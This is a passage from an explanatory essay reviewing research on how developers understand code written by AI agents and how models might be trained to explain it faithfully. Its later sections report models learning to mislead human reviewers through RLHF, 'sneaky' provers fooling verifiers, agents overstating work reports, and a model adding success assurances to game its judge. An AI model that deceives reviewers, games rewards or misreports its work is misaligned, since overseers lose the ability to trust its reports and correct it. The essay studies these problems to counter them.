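Litt also uses quizzes to check his understanding, and "micro-worlds", which are small interactive simulations. For the shop, a micro-world could be a page with one slider for the value of the goods and another for the voucher. If the owner set the goods to €60 and moved the voucher to €20, they would see that delivery stays free. But this is good evidence only if the page calls the shop's real function. If the agent writes a separate simulation, it can build in the same misunderstanding it would have put in a written explanation.

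Animations can help when a reader can follow the code but still has no feel for what it does. In *Interactive explanations*, Willison describes a program for drawing word clouds that Claude Code had written. Claude Code reported that the program used "Archimedean spiral placement with per-word random angular offset", which did not help him much. A linear walkthrough of the source showed him the program's structure, but he still had no intuition for how it placed the words. He then gave the walkthrough to Claude Code and asked for an animation. In the animation, a box shows where the program is trying to put the next word. If the box overlaps an existing word, the program moves it outwards along a spiral and tries again. Willison wrote that this made the algorithm clear to him.

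He doesn't want a lesson about everything. He thinks a guess and a quick look are enough for code that only fetches some data and prints it. Both he and Litt are experienced developers describing methods they chose for themselves, and neither reports testing what he learned.

### Lessons drawn from the agent's reasoning

Litt and Willison had to ask for their explanations, but *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes SHIELD, a prototype that offers lessons unprompted. The researchers, who work at the consulting company Accenture, are concerned with incidental learning, the knowledge people pick up as a by-product of solving a problem. Developers used to come across unfamiliar functions and alternative designs when they had to search for a fix, but they don't when they paste the error into an agent.

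They propose six principles for bringing this learning back:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Contextual | A lesson is about the code or design choice that the developer and the agent have just dealt with. |
| Grounded | The system chooses lessons using the agent's reasoning, not just the changed code. |
| Ambient | Lessons wait in the developer's editor and never interrupt the work. |
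| Selective | The system offers a lesson only when there is something worth learning. |
| Adaptive | Lessons depend on what the developer already knows. |
| Closed-loop | The system checks whether the developer has learned the lesson. |

In their example, a developer asks Claude Code to fix a program that resends failed payment messages. The program had always waited the same time before trying again. The agent makes it wait longer after each failure and adds a small random delay so that many programs don't all retry at the same moment. SHIELD has instructed the agent to record its reasons, the alternatives it considered and how confident it was. SHIELD uses this record to identify the concept behind the change, which it compares with a map of what the developer knows. It then queues a question asking the developer to explain the main idea. The answer shows partial understanding, so SHIELD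 writes a short lesson, asks a second question and updates the map.

The "grounded" principle relies on agents' stated reasons, which may be false. A lesson based on a false reason would give a false history of the code, though what it taught about retries could still be true. The principles also conflict with each other. A queue that never interrupts is easy to ignore, and if a busy developer doesn't open it, the system can't check whether they have learned anything. Some other researchers make people engage with a problem before they can see or accept the model's code, which is harder to ignore but slows down every task.

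Mehra and colleagues have demonstrated SHIELD inside their company and report "promising feedback". They have not yet run user studies, so nobody knows whether developers learn anything from it.

Some commercial products also have teaching modes. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) mentions Learning and Explanatory modes in Claude Code and Study Mode in OpenAI's ChatGPT, all designed to help users understand. It gives no results for any of them.

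All of these methods need an agent that understands the code well enough to teach it. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents can struggle to understand code.

### Code that people wrote, prompted or had never seen

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared how well people knew code they had written alone, code they had produced with a chat model and code they had never seen. This comparison helps show how much understanding a tutor would need to add. The experiment, at the University of Rostock, had 35 participants, including students, academic staff and professional developers.

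The study used three short Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each participant solved one by hand and one with the model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted four small errors in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants did not know in advance that they would have to search for errors.

| | Written by hand | Written with the model | Never seen |
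|---|---|---|---|
| Average programming time | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Marked lines that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

On average, people using the model spent ten minutes less programming and half a minute more searching, but they also missed more errors. This still seems a good tradeoff for a single function that nobody will look at again, but it may be a bad one for a large program that somebody has to change a year later. Some participants said they expected the difference to grow with the size of the task.

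People who worked with the model still did much better than people who had not seen the code before. Writing prompts and fitting the answers into a program evidently taught them something. Those who kept more of the model's code, or copied more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each error.

The model was also fairly weak: Qwen3-32B with its reasoning turned off. When the researchers tried it ten times on one of the tasks, its first attempt failed every time, so participants had to work on its code. A current agent would probably have solved all three tasks on the first attempt, leaving people with less reason to look at the result. As one participant said of the generated code, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

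### When an agent edits the files

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their files, showed them the diff and summarised each change. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an old model by now.

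Afterwards the students answered questions about their own programs, without seeing any code except the pieces shown in the questions:

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

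Guessing would score 50% on the second question, so agent users could barely recognise their own code. This may be partly because they had more code to remember. Their JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, who had completed less of the task.

The result in the last row is more encouraging. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the site behaves. If the second explanation is right, the agent users learned much of what a shop owner needs to know about a program, but less of what a programmer needs.

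The students then had 20 minutes to add three features, including a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. According to the researchers' analysis, two effects cancelled out. Agent users started with more complete programs, which added about 18 percentage points, but they understood those programs less well, which subtracted about 20. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the figures are based on correlations.

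Of these experiments, the study also comes closest to testing explanations for agent-written code, but it can't isolate their effect because every agent user received summaries. It shows only that summaries and diffs together didn't close the gap. Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted new edits without reviewing them. However, the first group had also scored higher on a web programming test before they started.

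The six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 64%, while those who simply copied the task's requirements into their prompts averaged 65%. This is weak evidence against explanations, since the sample is small and students may ask for an explanation because they are already lost. A request such as "First, explain the whole project" also can't teach anyone about code that the agent hasn't written yet.

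### Where agent users look

People can't learn from a summary they don't read. For *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues recorded the screens of 11 students who worked for 20 minutes with GitHub's Copilot Chat and 20 minutes with Cursor's coding agent. The students worked on their own project in one session and on an unfamiliar codebase in the other.

The researchers recorded what the students looked at between prompts. When students used the agent, they read code in 29% of these intervals on their own projects and 34% on the unfamiliar codebase, compared with 73% and 62% when they used the chat assistant. They looked at the running app in 83% of the intervals with the agent and 47% with chat. The most common pattern with the agent was to go straight from the prompt to the app without reading the code or the agent's message about it.

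They also asked the agent very few questions, so a tutor that explains code only when asked would rarely have explained anything. About a quarter of prompts to the chat assistant were questions about how the code worked, compared with 6% of prompts to the agent on the unfamiliar codebase and none on the students' own projects.

The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because people have to look at a file to put a chat assistant's suggestions into it. Running the app is also a sensible way to check many claims. Schutz and colleagues didn't measure comprehension, so their study can't show that the students understood less when they read less.

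The students also wore electroencephalography (EEG) headsets, which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The readings suggested that the agent did not reduce mental effort, and that effort may even have been higher with it. But the signals were noisy, and two of the agent sessions produced no usable recording.

The screen recordings are more useful than the brain data for designing explanations. Users often skip the agent's closing message, so an explanation is more likely to reach them if it lets them try something in the running program, as a micro-world does.

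### Which ways of using AI preserved learning

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (January 2026) report an experiment they ran through an Anthropic research programme. The participants were 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solutions.

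Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to find them. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

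| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
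| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people without AI. This doesn't show that explanations make up for the learning lost to AI, because the participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who want to understand something would probably learn more with any tool. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

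Of the 25 AI users with a screen recording, 21 asked for at least one explanation, so asking for one did not set the high scorers apart. The high scorers seem to have put in more effort, either by writing the code themselves or by working through code they had asked for. The people who kept sending errors back to the assistant were also busy, but they were trying to get the code fixed rather than to understand it.

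The quiz tested people's knowledge of Trio, not of the programs they had written, so it is better evidence about learning a skill than about understanding a codebase. Anthropic expects agents to affect skills more than this chat assistant did, because agents leave people with less to do.

AI doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations of concepts, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it. In other trials with a total of 1,222 participants, AI help improved people's immediate results but worsened their later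 performance without it, especially if they had asked for solutions rather than hints. People again chose what to ask for, so the comparisons between kinds of request have the same weakness as the six patterns.

Research on memory gives Litt's quizzes some indirect support. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and others in which people who relied on an external aid did worse on a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test in advance but still had to use the aid, most of the loss disappeared. This suggests that expecting a quiz might change how a developer reads an agent's code.

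Expecting a quiz may not be enough, though. According to Anthropic, participants in the Trio experiment also knew that a quiz was coming, and the AI group still did worse. Participants were asked to work quickly and were paid the same whatever their score. Developers would have a stronger reason to learn if they had to pass a quiz before the agent continued, but none of these experiments tested that.

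### Explanations that raised confidence

Someone can read an explanation carefully and still get nothing from it. Kaufman and Murali gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an assertion written by a model. They had to decide whether the assertion was right for the function. They identified 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

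One of the functions returns the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returns [1]. The incorrect assertion requires [1, 1], but only 10% of the people who saw it noticed that it was wrong. Of those who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it.

Some assertions came with a comment in ordinary language, which was exact, under-specified, over-specified or incorrect, as defined earlier. Overall, comments didn't make people significantly more accurate, even when they were exact. People spent longer on the task with an exact comment, about 115 seconds compared with 94 seconds without one.

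Under-specified comments seemed to do harm, reducing the odds of a right answer by 42% compared with exact comments (an odds ratio of 0.58). For example, if 65% of people answered correctly with an exact comment, about 52% would do so with an under-specified one. Average confidence was 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for people who saw no comment.

These comments contained nothing false about the assertions. One described the result as sorted and containing elements from both lists, but left out that no element appears twice. A reader who checks such a comment will find it true and may not look for what is missing. This is a good reason to check how complete an explanation is, as well as whether it is sound. The evidence is not overwhelming, because a difference in accuracy this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time and the researchers made several comparisons.

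Ten programmers also thought aloud while judging five assertions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, they read the English text first, then used the code to confirm what they expected. Some compared the assertion with the description clause by clause, some traced its logic, and others tried examples that should pass or fail. Assertions were easier to judge when they could be compared clause by clause.

People judged an assertion to be wrong in 29 cases, and in 18 of these they used an example that broke it. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a mistake and used the example to confirm it. They gave only 11 wrong answers in total, and 7 of those came from the 12 cases in which they relied at least partly on intuition. An agent could help by supplying the example before the programmer suspects a mistake. It might ask, "What should this function return for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]?" A programmer who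 answered "[1]" could then compare that with what the assertion requires.

Kaufman and Murali used functions short enough for a survey, and GPT-3.5 wrote the comments. The model's age matters less here than in most studies, because the researchers checked each comment's type by hand. But each comment was only one or two sentences long, without background, examples or anything to try out, so the results provide little evidence about explainers like Litt's.

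Other research has found that written explanations can help people understand code. Kaufman and Murali mention ComCat, a system that uses experts' guidance to write comments and improved developers' understanding. They also mention a study in which formally verified annotations helped people understand programs. But their own experiment shows that adding a comment, even an accurate one, is not enough.

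### Which measures show understanding

These studies measured different things, and people can do well on each measure without understanding much of the code:

| Measure | How someone could do well without understanding the code |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | They enjoy finishing quickly. |
| Confidence | They find the explanation clear. |
| Quiz score | They remember names or phrases. |
| Finding a planted error | They remember what the line looked like before. |
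| Predicting the output | They know what the program does but not how. |
| Making a later change without AI | The code is well organised, or they add a patch that works but doesn't fit the design. |

Satisfaction is the weakest measure. In a study by Balepur and colleagues, agent users reported a weaker understanding of their code than chatbot users did, but still preferred the agent.

People may have a reasonable sense of how well they know a piece of code without being able to tell whether a particular judgement about it is right, which a reviewer needs to do before approving a change. Kaufman and Murali found no significant relationship between how sure people were and whether they were right. But the students who built the game could predict fairly well how they would do on the questions about their code, and in Rostock, each extra point that people gave their own understanding on a five-point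 scale went with about 20% less time per error found.

Quiz results depend on which questions are asked. The agent users would have scored very poorly on a test that asked only which piece of code was theirs, but as well as the chatbot users on one that asked only what would happen after a change. The person responsible for a program rarely needs to recognise the exact wording of a line.

Finding a planted error looks more like real work, but memory can help here too. Oertel and colleagues asked people how they had found each error. People said they had remembered the original in 59% of cases for code they had written by hand and 34% for code they had produced with the model. Part of the advantage of writing code by hand may therefore fade within weeks, and a later test would show how much remains.

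Asking readers to predict a program's output is a good way to measure whether an explanation has taught them what the program does. Running the program gives the right answer, so nobody has to judge how good the explanation sounds. A convincing but false explanation, such as "two dollars a day" for `late_fee`, would raise a reader's confidence but lower their score. Correct predictions may be all the understanding the librarian needs, but a programmer needs more, because someone can predict every fee without knowing where to change the limit.

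Making a later change without AI comes closest to what Naur meant by having the theory of a program. But the people being compared have to start from the same code, or the comparison partly measures whose program was better, as it did with the tic-tac-toe game. Counting passed tests also doesn't show whether a change fits the program's design, which was the problem in Naur's compiler story, so somebody who knows the program has to judge that.

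At companies where agents write most of the code, making a change without AI is becoming unusual, so a more realistic test may be to show people an agent's plan and see whether they notice a flaw in it. Suppose the agent plans to give the shop's regular customers 10% off by reducing `subtotal`. A customer with €52 of goods would then pay €46.80 for them, plus €4.90 for delivery, which used to be free. An owner who knows how the delivery rule works could object before the agent writes any code.

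A fair trial of explainers would give everyone the same agent-written change and the same total time. Some people would get only the diff, some an explainer, and some an explainer with a quiz. A few weeks later, they would all have to predict what the program does and find the flaw in a plan. In the closest study that Oertel and colleagues mention, Chou and others showed only 16 developers a graph of an agent-written project rather than an explainer. The developers' understanding shifted towards how the project's parts were connected.

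## Training models to explain faithfully

Readers and tools can check an agent's explanations, but the companies that build agents could also train them to write more faithful ones. Code models commonly learn through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each task, a reward function scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This reinforces any behavior that raises the score, whether or not the reward's designers wanted it.

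### Approval by readers

The simplest reward is a reader's opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the main model learns to write answers with high predicted ratings. A librarian who rarely sees a book more than ten days late might give the explanation "two dollars a day" the top rating, so the model would learn to write more explanations like it.

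A textbook, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), warns that people may give high ratings to wrong answers that look convincing. It also describes a common safeguard, a penalty that keeps the model's output close to what it wrote before training on those ratings. The penalty discourages gibberish that happens to score well, but it is unlikely to prevent fluent false explanations, because they look much like ordinary text.

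Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how such training affects the programs a model writes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because reviewers in a pilot had mostly judged programs by running two or three simple tests. Ten students then had up to ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

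Students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs after it was trained, although the share of correct programs barely changed. They accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a student wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing all the tests instead of the two simplest, it solved more problems and misled people far less often.

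The study also tested arguments, which are closer to explanations than programs are. Models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, and people again accepted more wrong answers after the models were trained. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards wasn't given the story at all, so it could only score how persuasive an argument sounded. When they fixed both flaws and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They fixed only one of the two versions of this experiment and did not repeat the tests with people.

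The same software cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics didn't rerun the programming experiment. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique with a reply from Wen's team, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result. Wen's team replied that withholding the story imitated people who have too little time to read it.

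That reply describes hurried code reviewers fairly well, since someone who rates an explanation without running the program is in the same position as the model that was never given the story. But the study shows less about human feedback in general than its title suggests, and its models are small and long out of date.

### Required facts and consistent explanations

Xu and colleagues proposed that coding systems should justify their programs, and sketched two rewards for training them. One requires the justification to mention a fact that matters in the field. For example, a model that builds an upload server for profile pictures would earn this reward only if it discussed the rule that users may upload only .png files.

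Rewarding a model for stating required facts would teach it to mention what experts consider important. It could also teach the model to write "the server accepts only .png files" above code that saves everything, because the reward checks whether the text states the rule, not whether the code enforces it. Somebody also has to list the required facts in advance. That is feasible for known security rules, but nobody would have listed the shop agent's decision about vouchers.

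The other reward is for consistency. If someone rewrites a program without changing what it does, the model's justifications of the two versions should agree. In Xu and colleagues' example, one version of the server has no check on the file type, and the other has a check that only logs a warning. Both save every file. This reward would discourage a model from being misled by names or by an `if` that looks like a safeguard, but a model could also earn it by giving every program the same vague explanation, such as "this code handles uploads". Trainers could prevent that by adding mutants, for which the explanation has to change. Xu and colleagues tested neither reward.

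### Rewards that run the code

A model can't earn a reward just by sounding right if the score depends on what the program does. But each such reward still has its own loophole. Here is how five explanations of `late_fee` would do for delays of 0 to 14 days:

| Explanation | Mentions the cap | Assertions all pass | Fees that a literal reader predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two dollars a day, at most 20" | yes | yes | 15 of 15 |
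| "Two dollars a day" | no | no | 11 of 15 |
| "Three dollars a day, at most 20" | yes | no | 6 of 15 |
| "Never more than 20" | yes | yes | can only guess |
| The code restated line by line in English | yes | yes | 15 of 15 |

A model rewarded only for assertions that pass would learn to make safe claims such as "never more than 20". A mutant of `late_fee` that charges one dollar a day also satisfies that claim, so a trainer could reduce the reward when the model's assertions fail to rule it out.

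Prediction tests reward completeness as well as soundness, and so do round-trip tests, in which a model rebuilds the program from the explanation. However, an explanation that just recites the code gets full marks on both. The trainer could prevent this by using a reader that is bad at following code, which is also closer to the librarian's situation.

An explanation can also score well just because it contains the answers. *TRUE* (Yujiao Yang, 2026) guards against this by requiring the explanation to list the steps for solving a problem without stating any intermediate value or the final answer. A separate model then follows the steps without seeing the problem. On a benchmark of questions about code, that model reproduced about 95% of the answers that the original model had got right. Yang used the method to evaluate explanations, not to train a model. For training on code, choosing the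 test inputs after the model has written its explanation would probably be enough to keep the answers out.

### Training the inside of a model instead of its text

*Decodable but Not Faithful*, by Ananthula and Kumarappan, describes an attempt to train GPT-2 to explain code faithfully. The model read a piece of code, wrote an explanation, and then added short tags for facts such as the running time. An ordinary program supplied the correct facts. During training, a small classifier tried to read those facts from the model's internal state as it processed the explanation, and the model received a penalty whenever the classifier failed. The resulting explanations gave the right running time in only about 18% of cases, less often than guessing would have.

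The classifier scored 98.6% on average for the model trained with the penalty, compared with 28.6% for a model trained without it. In a simpler, artificial task, the internal state also influenced what the model wrote next. When the researchers replaced the state for one explanation with the state for another, the tag changed to match in 73–89% of cases, compared with 31% without the penalty.

The explanations were still false. For a sorting function, the model correctly tagged the running time as growing with the square of the list's length. But its explanation read "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave a running time proportional to the length.

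The training did not reward the text for being true, so the model could satisfy the classifier without writing a single true sentence. Making the penalty 10,000 times heavier did not improve the text, because the classifier was already right after one pass through the training data and the penalty was by then almost zero. A GPT-2 pretrained on other English texts did no better than one trained from scratch.

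The 18% is also less surprising because the model was copying its training examples, which were explanations that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong code. The study therefore shows that a penalty on a model's internal state didn't undo bad examples, but it leaves open whether a model trained on good examples would explain code falsely. The result is still a useful warning for anyone who finds the right fact inside a model and concludes that its explanation must be right. Ananthula and Kumarappan recommend reinforcement learning in which a program checks the claims the model actually writes.

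### Rewarding predictions about the model

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did use the prediction test to reward the text, although they wanted it to be faithful to the model's reasoning rather than to a program. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. A second model read the first model's reasoning and predicted how the first model would answer the same question without the cue. Training rewarded reasoning that led to correct predictions, so the reasoning had to show accurately whether the cue had influenced the answer.

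This training raised scores by 35 points on a measure that balances missed influences against false alarms. It worked better than describing the test to the model in its prompt or asking it to reason for longer. But when the second question was an ordinary variation, such as the same question about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture, predictions improved by only 2 points. The benefit also didn't extend to cues against an answer rather than for one. The models seem mostly to have learned to report the kind of influence that the researchers had planted. If trainers planted many examples of copying, a coding agent trained this way might learn to admit that it copied a queue from the email code, but still not mention a timeout that made it choose the queue.

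Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore looked for odd behaviour in real conversations instead of planting cues. In one, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script with this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. An AI agent found such cases and tested possible causes for about one or two dollars per case.

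The researchers used the cases to train models to say whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. The models improved, even on kinds of prompts they had not been trained on. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and mixed results. So a model may learn to answer "Would you have said the same if the parameters had other names?" long before it learns to volunteer that it relied on the names. This is a reason to ask an agent specific questions about its choices, though the person has to think of the questions.

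### Writing for a weaker checker

Another approach is to reward a strong model for answers that a much weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They first trained a model by rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds to check each one got worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

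They then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The verifier trains to tell the two kinds apart, and then the prover trains against the improved verifier. Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, although no person had taken part in the training. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch.

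After training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as they had been before, and it solved more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as about 60% and 80%. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but it was unstable with a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard to read.

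The game should suit explanations of code, since running the program shows which ones are false. A sneaky explainer would try to make the verifier accept "two dollars a day", and the verifier would then have to learn to check long delays. The game would need some adapting because an explanation, unlike a maths answer that is either right or wrong, can be true and still leave out too much. The results for people may not carry over from short sums to a code change across sixty files.

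Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem and is trained only to be right. The other, the translator, rewrites the finished solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the answer. The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and only 22.3% for a model trained with their version of the ordinary game. Kim and Lee note that the comparison may be unfair to the ordinary game, because its model had no chance to work out the problem before writing its proof. They didn't test the translations on people, so it isn't clear that anyone would find them easier to check.

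### Punishing false claims

For work reports, the reward could come from a detector that compares each claim with the work record. Yang and colleagues, who built such a detector, expect problems if training punishes only false claims. If each false claim loses a point, an agent that makes ten claims, nine of them true, scores −1, while one that writes only "I made some changes" scores 0, so training would favour the useless report. Adding a point for every true claim would fix this, but it would also reward padding the report with trivial claims such as "I opened the file".

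They propose an evaluation that would expose the problem. The work and its record stay the same, and only the report changes. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have updated seven places in a program with a tooltip, a small help text. For one of them, a button on a chart, it had only added the line that makes tooltips available. With invented wording, the three reports could look like this:

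| Report | Score for the task | Score for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated: "All seven places now have the tooltip." | same | lower, because one claim is false |
| Faithful: "Six places have the tooltip. The chart button still needs it." | same | highest |
| Over-hedged: "I worked on the tooltips but can't say whether any of them are in place." | same | lower, because it hides real progress |

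The scores for the code and for the accuracy of the report have to stay separate. If an evaluator adds them up, an agent can make up for a false report with good code. An evaluator that accepts reports without checking them will also give more credit for the task to an overstated report than to an accurate one.

Yang and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, but trainers could use it before training starts. They would write the three reports for a few dozen finished tasks and see how a candidate reward ranks them. A reward that ranks the over-hedged report first will train the model to leave things out.

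Another problem is that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may drift towards the false claims the detector misses, without anything like an intention to deceive. Yang and colleagues' own detector missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. Training against it would make the claims it catches rarer, but the ones it misses aren't penalised. Similarly, a model in Qwen-AgentWorld had to predict how a software environment would respond to an agent, and it learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. This raised the scores from the model judging them but didn't make the predictions more accurate.

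A stronger detector helps, as does retraining it on attempts to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues measured how long a sneaky prover needed to beat verifiers of different sizes. The prover could beat verifiers with a thousandth of its computing power until the fourth round of training. From the round after the initial one, it could not beat those with a hundredth of its computing power in the time the researchers allowed, though longer or cleverer attacks might still have worked. A company that trains against a detector can't use the same detector to show that the training succeeded, so it needs a separate check, such as people comparing a random sample of reports with the records.

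### Prompts, tools and a separate explainer

Few software teams can train a leading model. The easiest alternative is to ask for better explanations in the prompt. Hase and Potts's comparison is evidence against relying on this, but it concerned planted cues, and asking "What did you decide that I didn't specify?" takes almost no effort.

A tool that copies commands and their results into the text is more dependable for anything a computer can record. It works with any model, and readers can check the result without knowing how the model was trained. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that each claim of success in a work report should identify the version it covers, the conditions of the check, the supporting record, and what is still unchecked. For example, the agent that tried its plugin only with a stand-in could have added that it had not tested the real software. Nobody has tested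 whether such reports lead to better decisions, and they don't stop an agent from misinterpreting real output or leaving something out.

A separate explainer reads code that the coding agent wrote, so it isn't reporting on its own work, which removes one source of bias. If it doesn't see the agent's summary, it is less likely to repeat the agent's misreading, though two models from the same family may well make the same mistake. A company could also train the explainer without making the coding agent worse at programming, which is the main advantage of Kim and Lee's design. However, the finished code doesn't show what the agent tried or why, so the explainer needs the work record to explain anything beyond what the code does.

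Tools and a second model are therefore the better choice for most teams today. Training has more to offer in deciding which of a hundred true facts a person needs to hear, where neither tools nor a second model helps much. A prediction reward could teach this if the trainer chose the questions well. In the shop example, the reader would have to predict the delivery charge for €60 of goods with a €20 voucher, and an explanation that never mentioned vouchers would usually fail to earn the reward.
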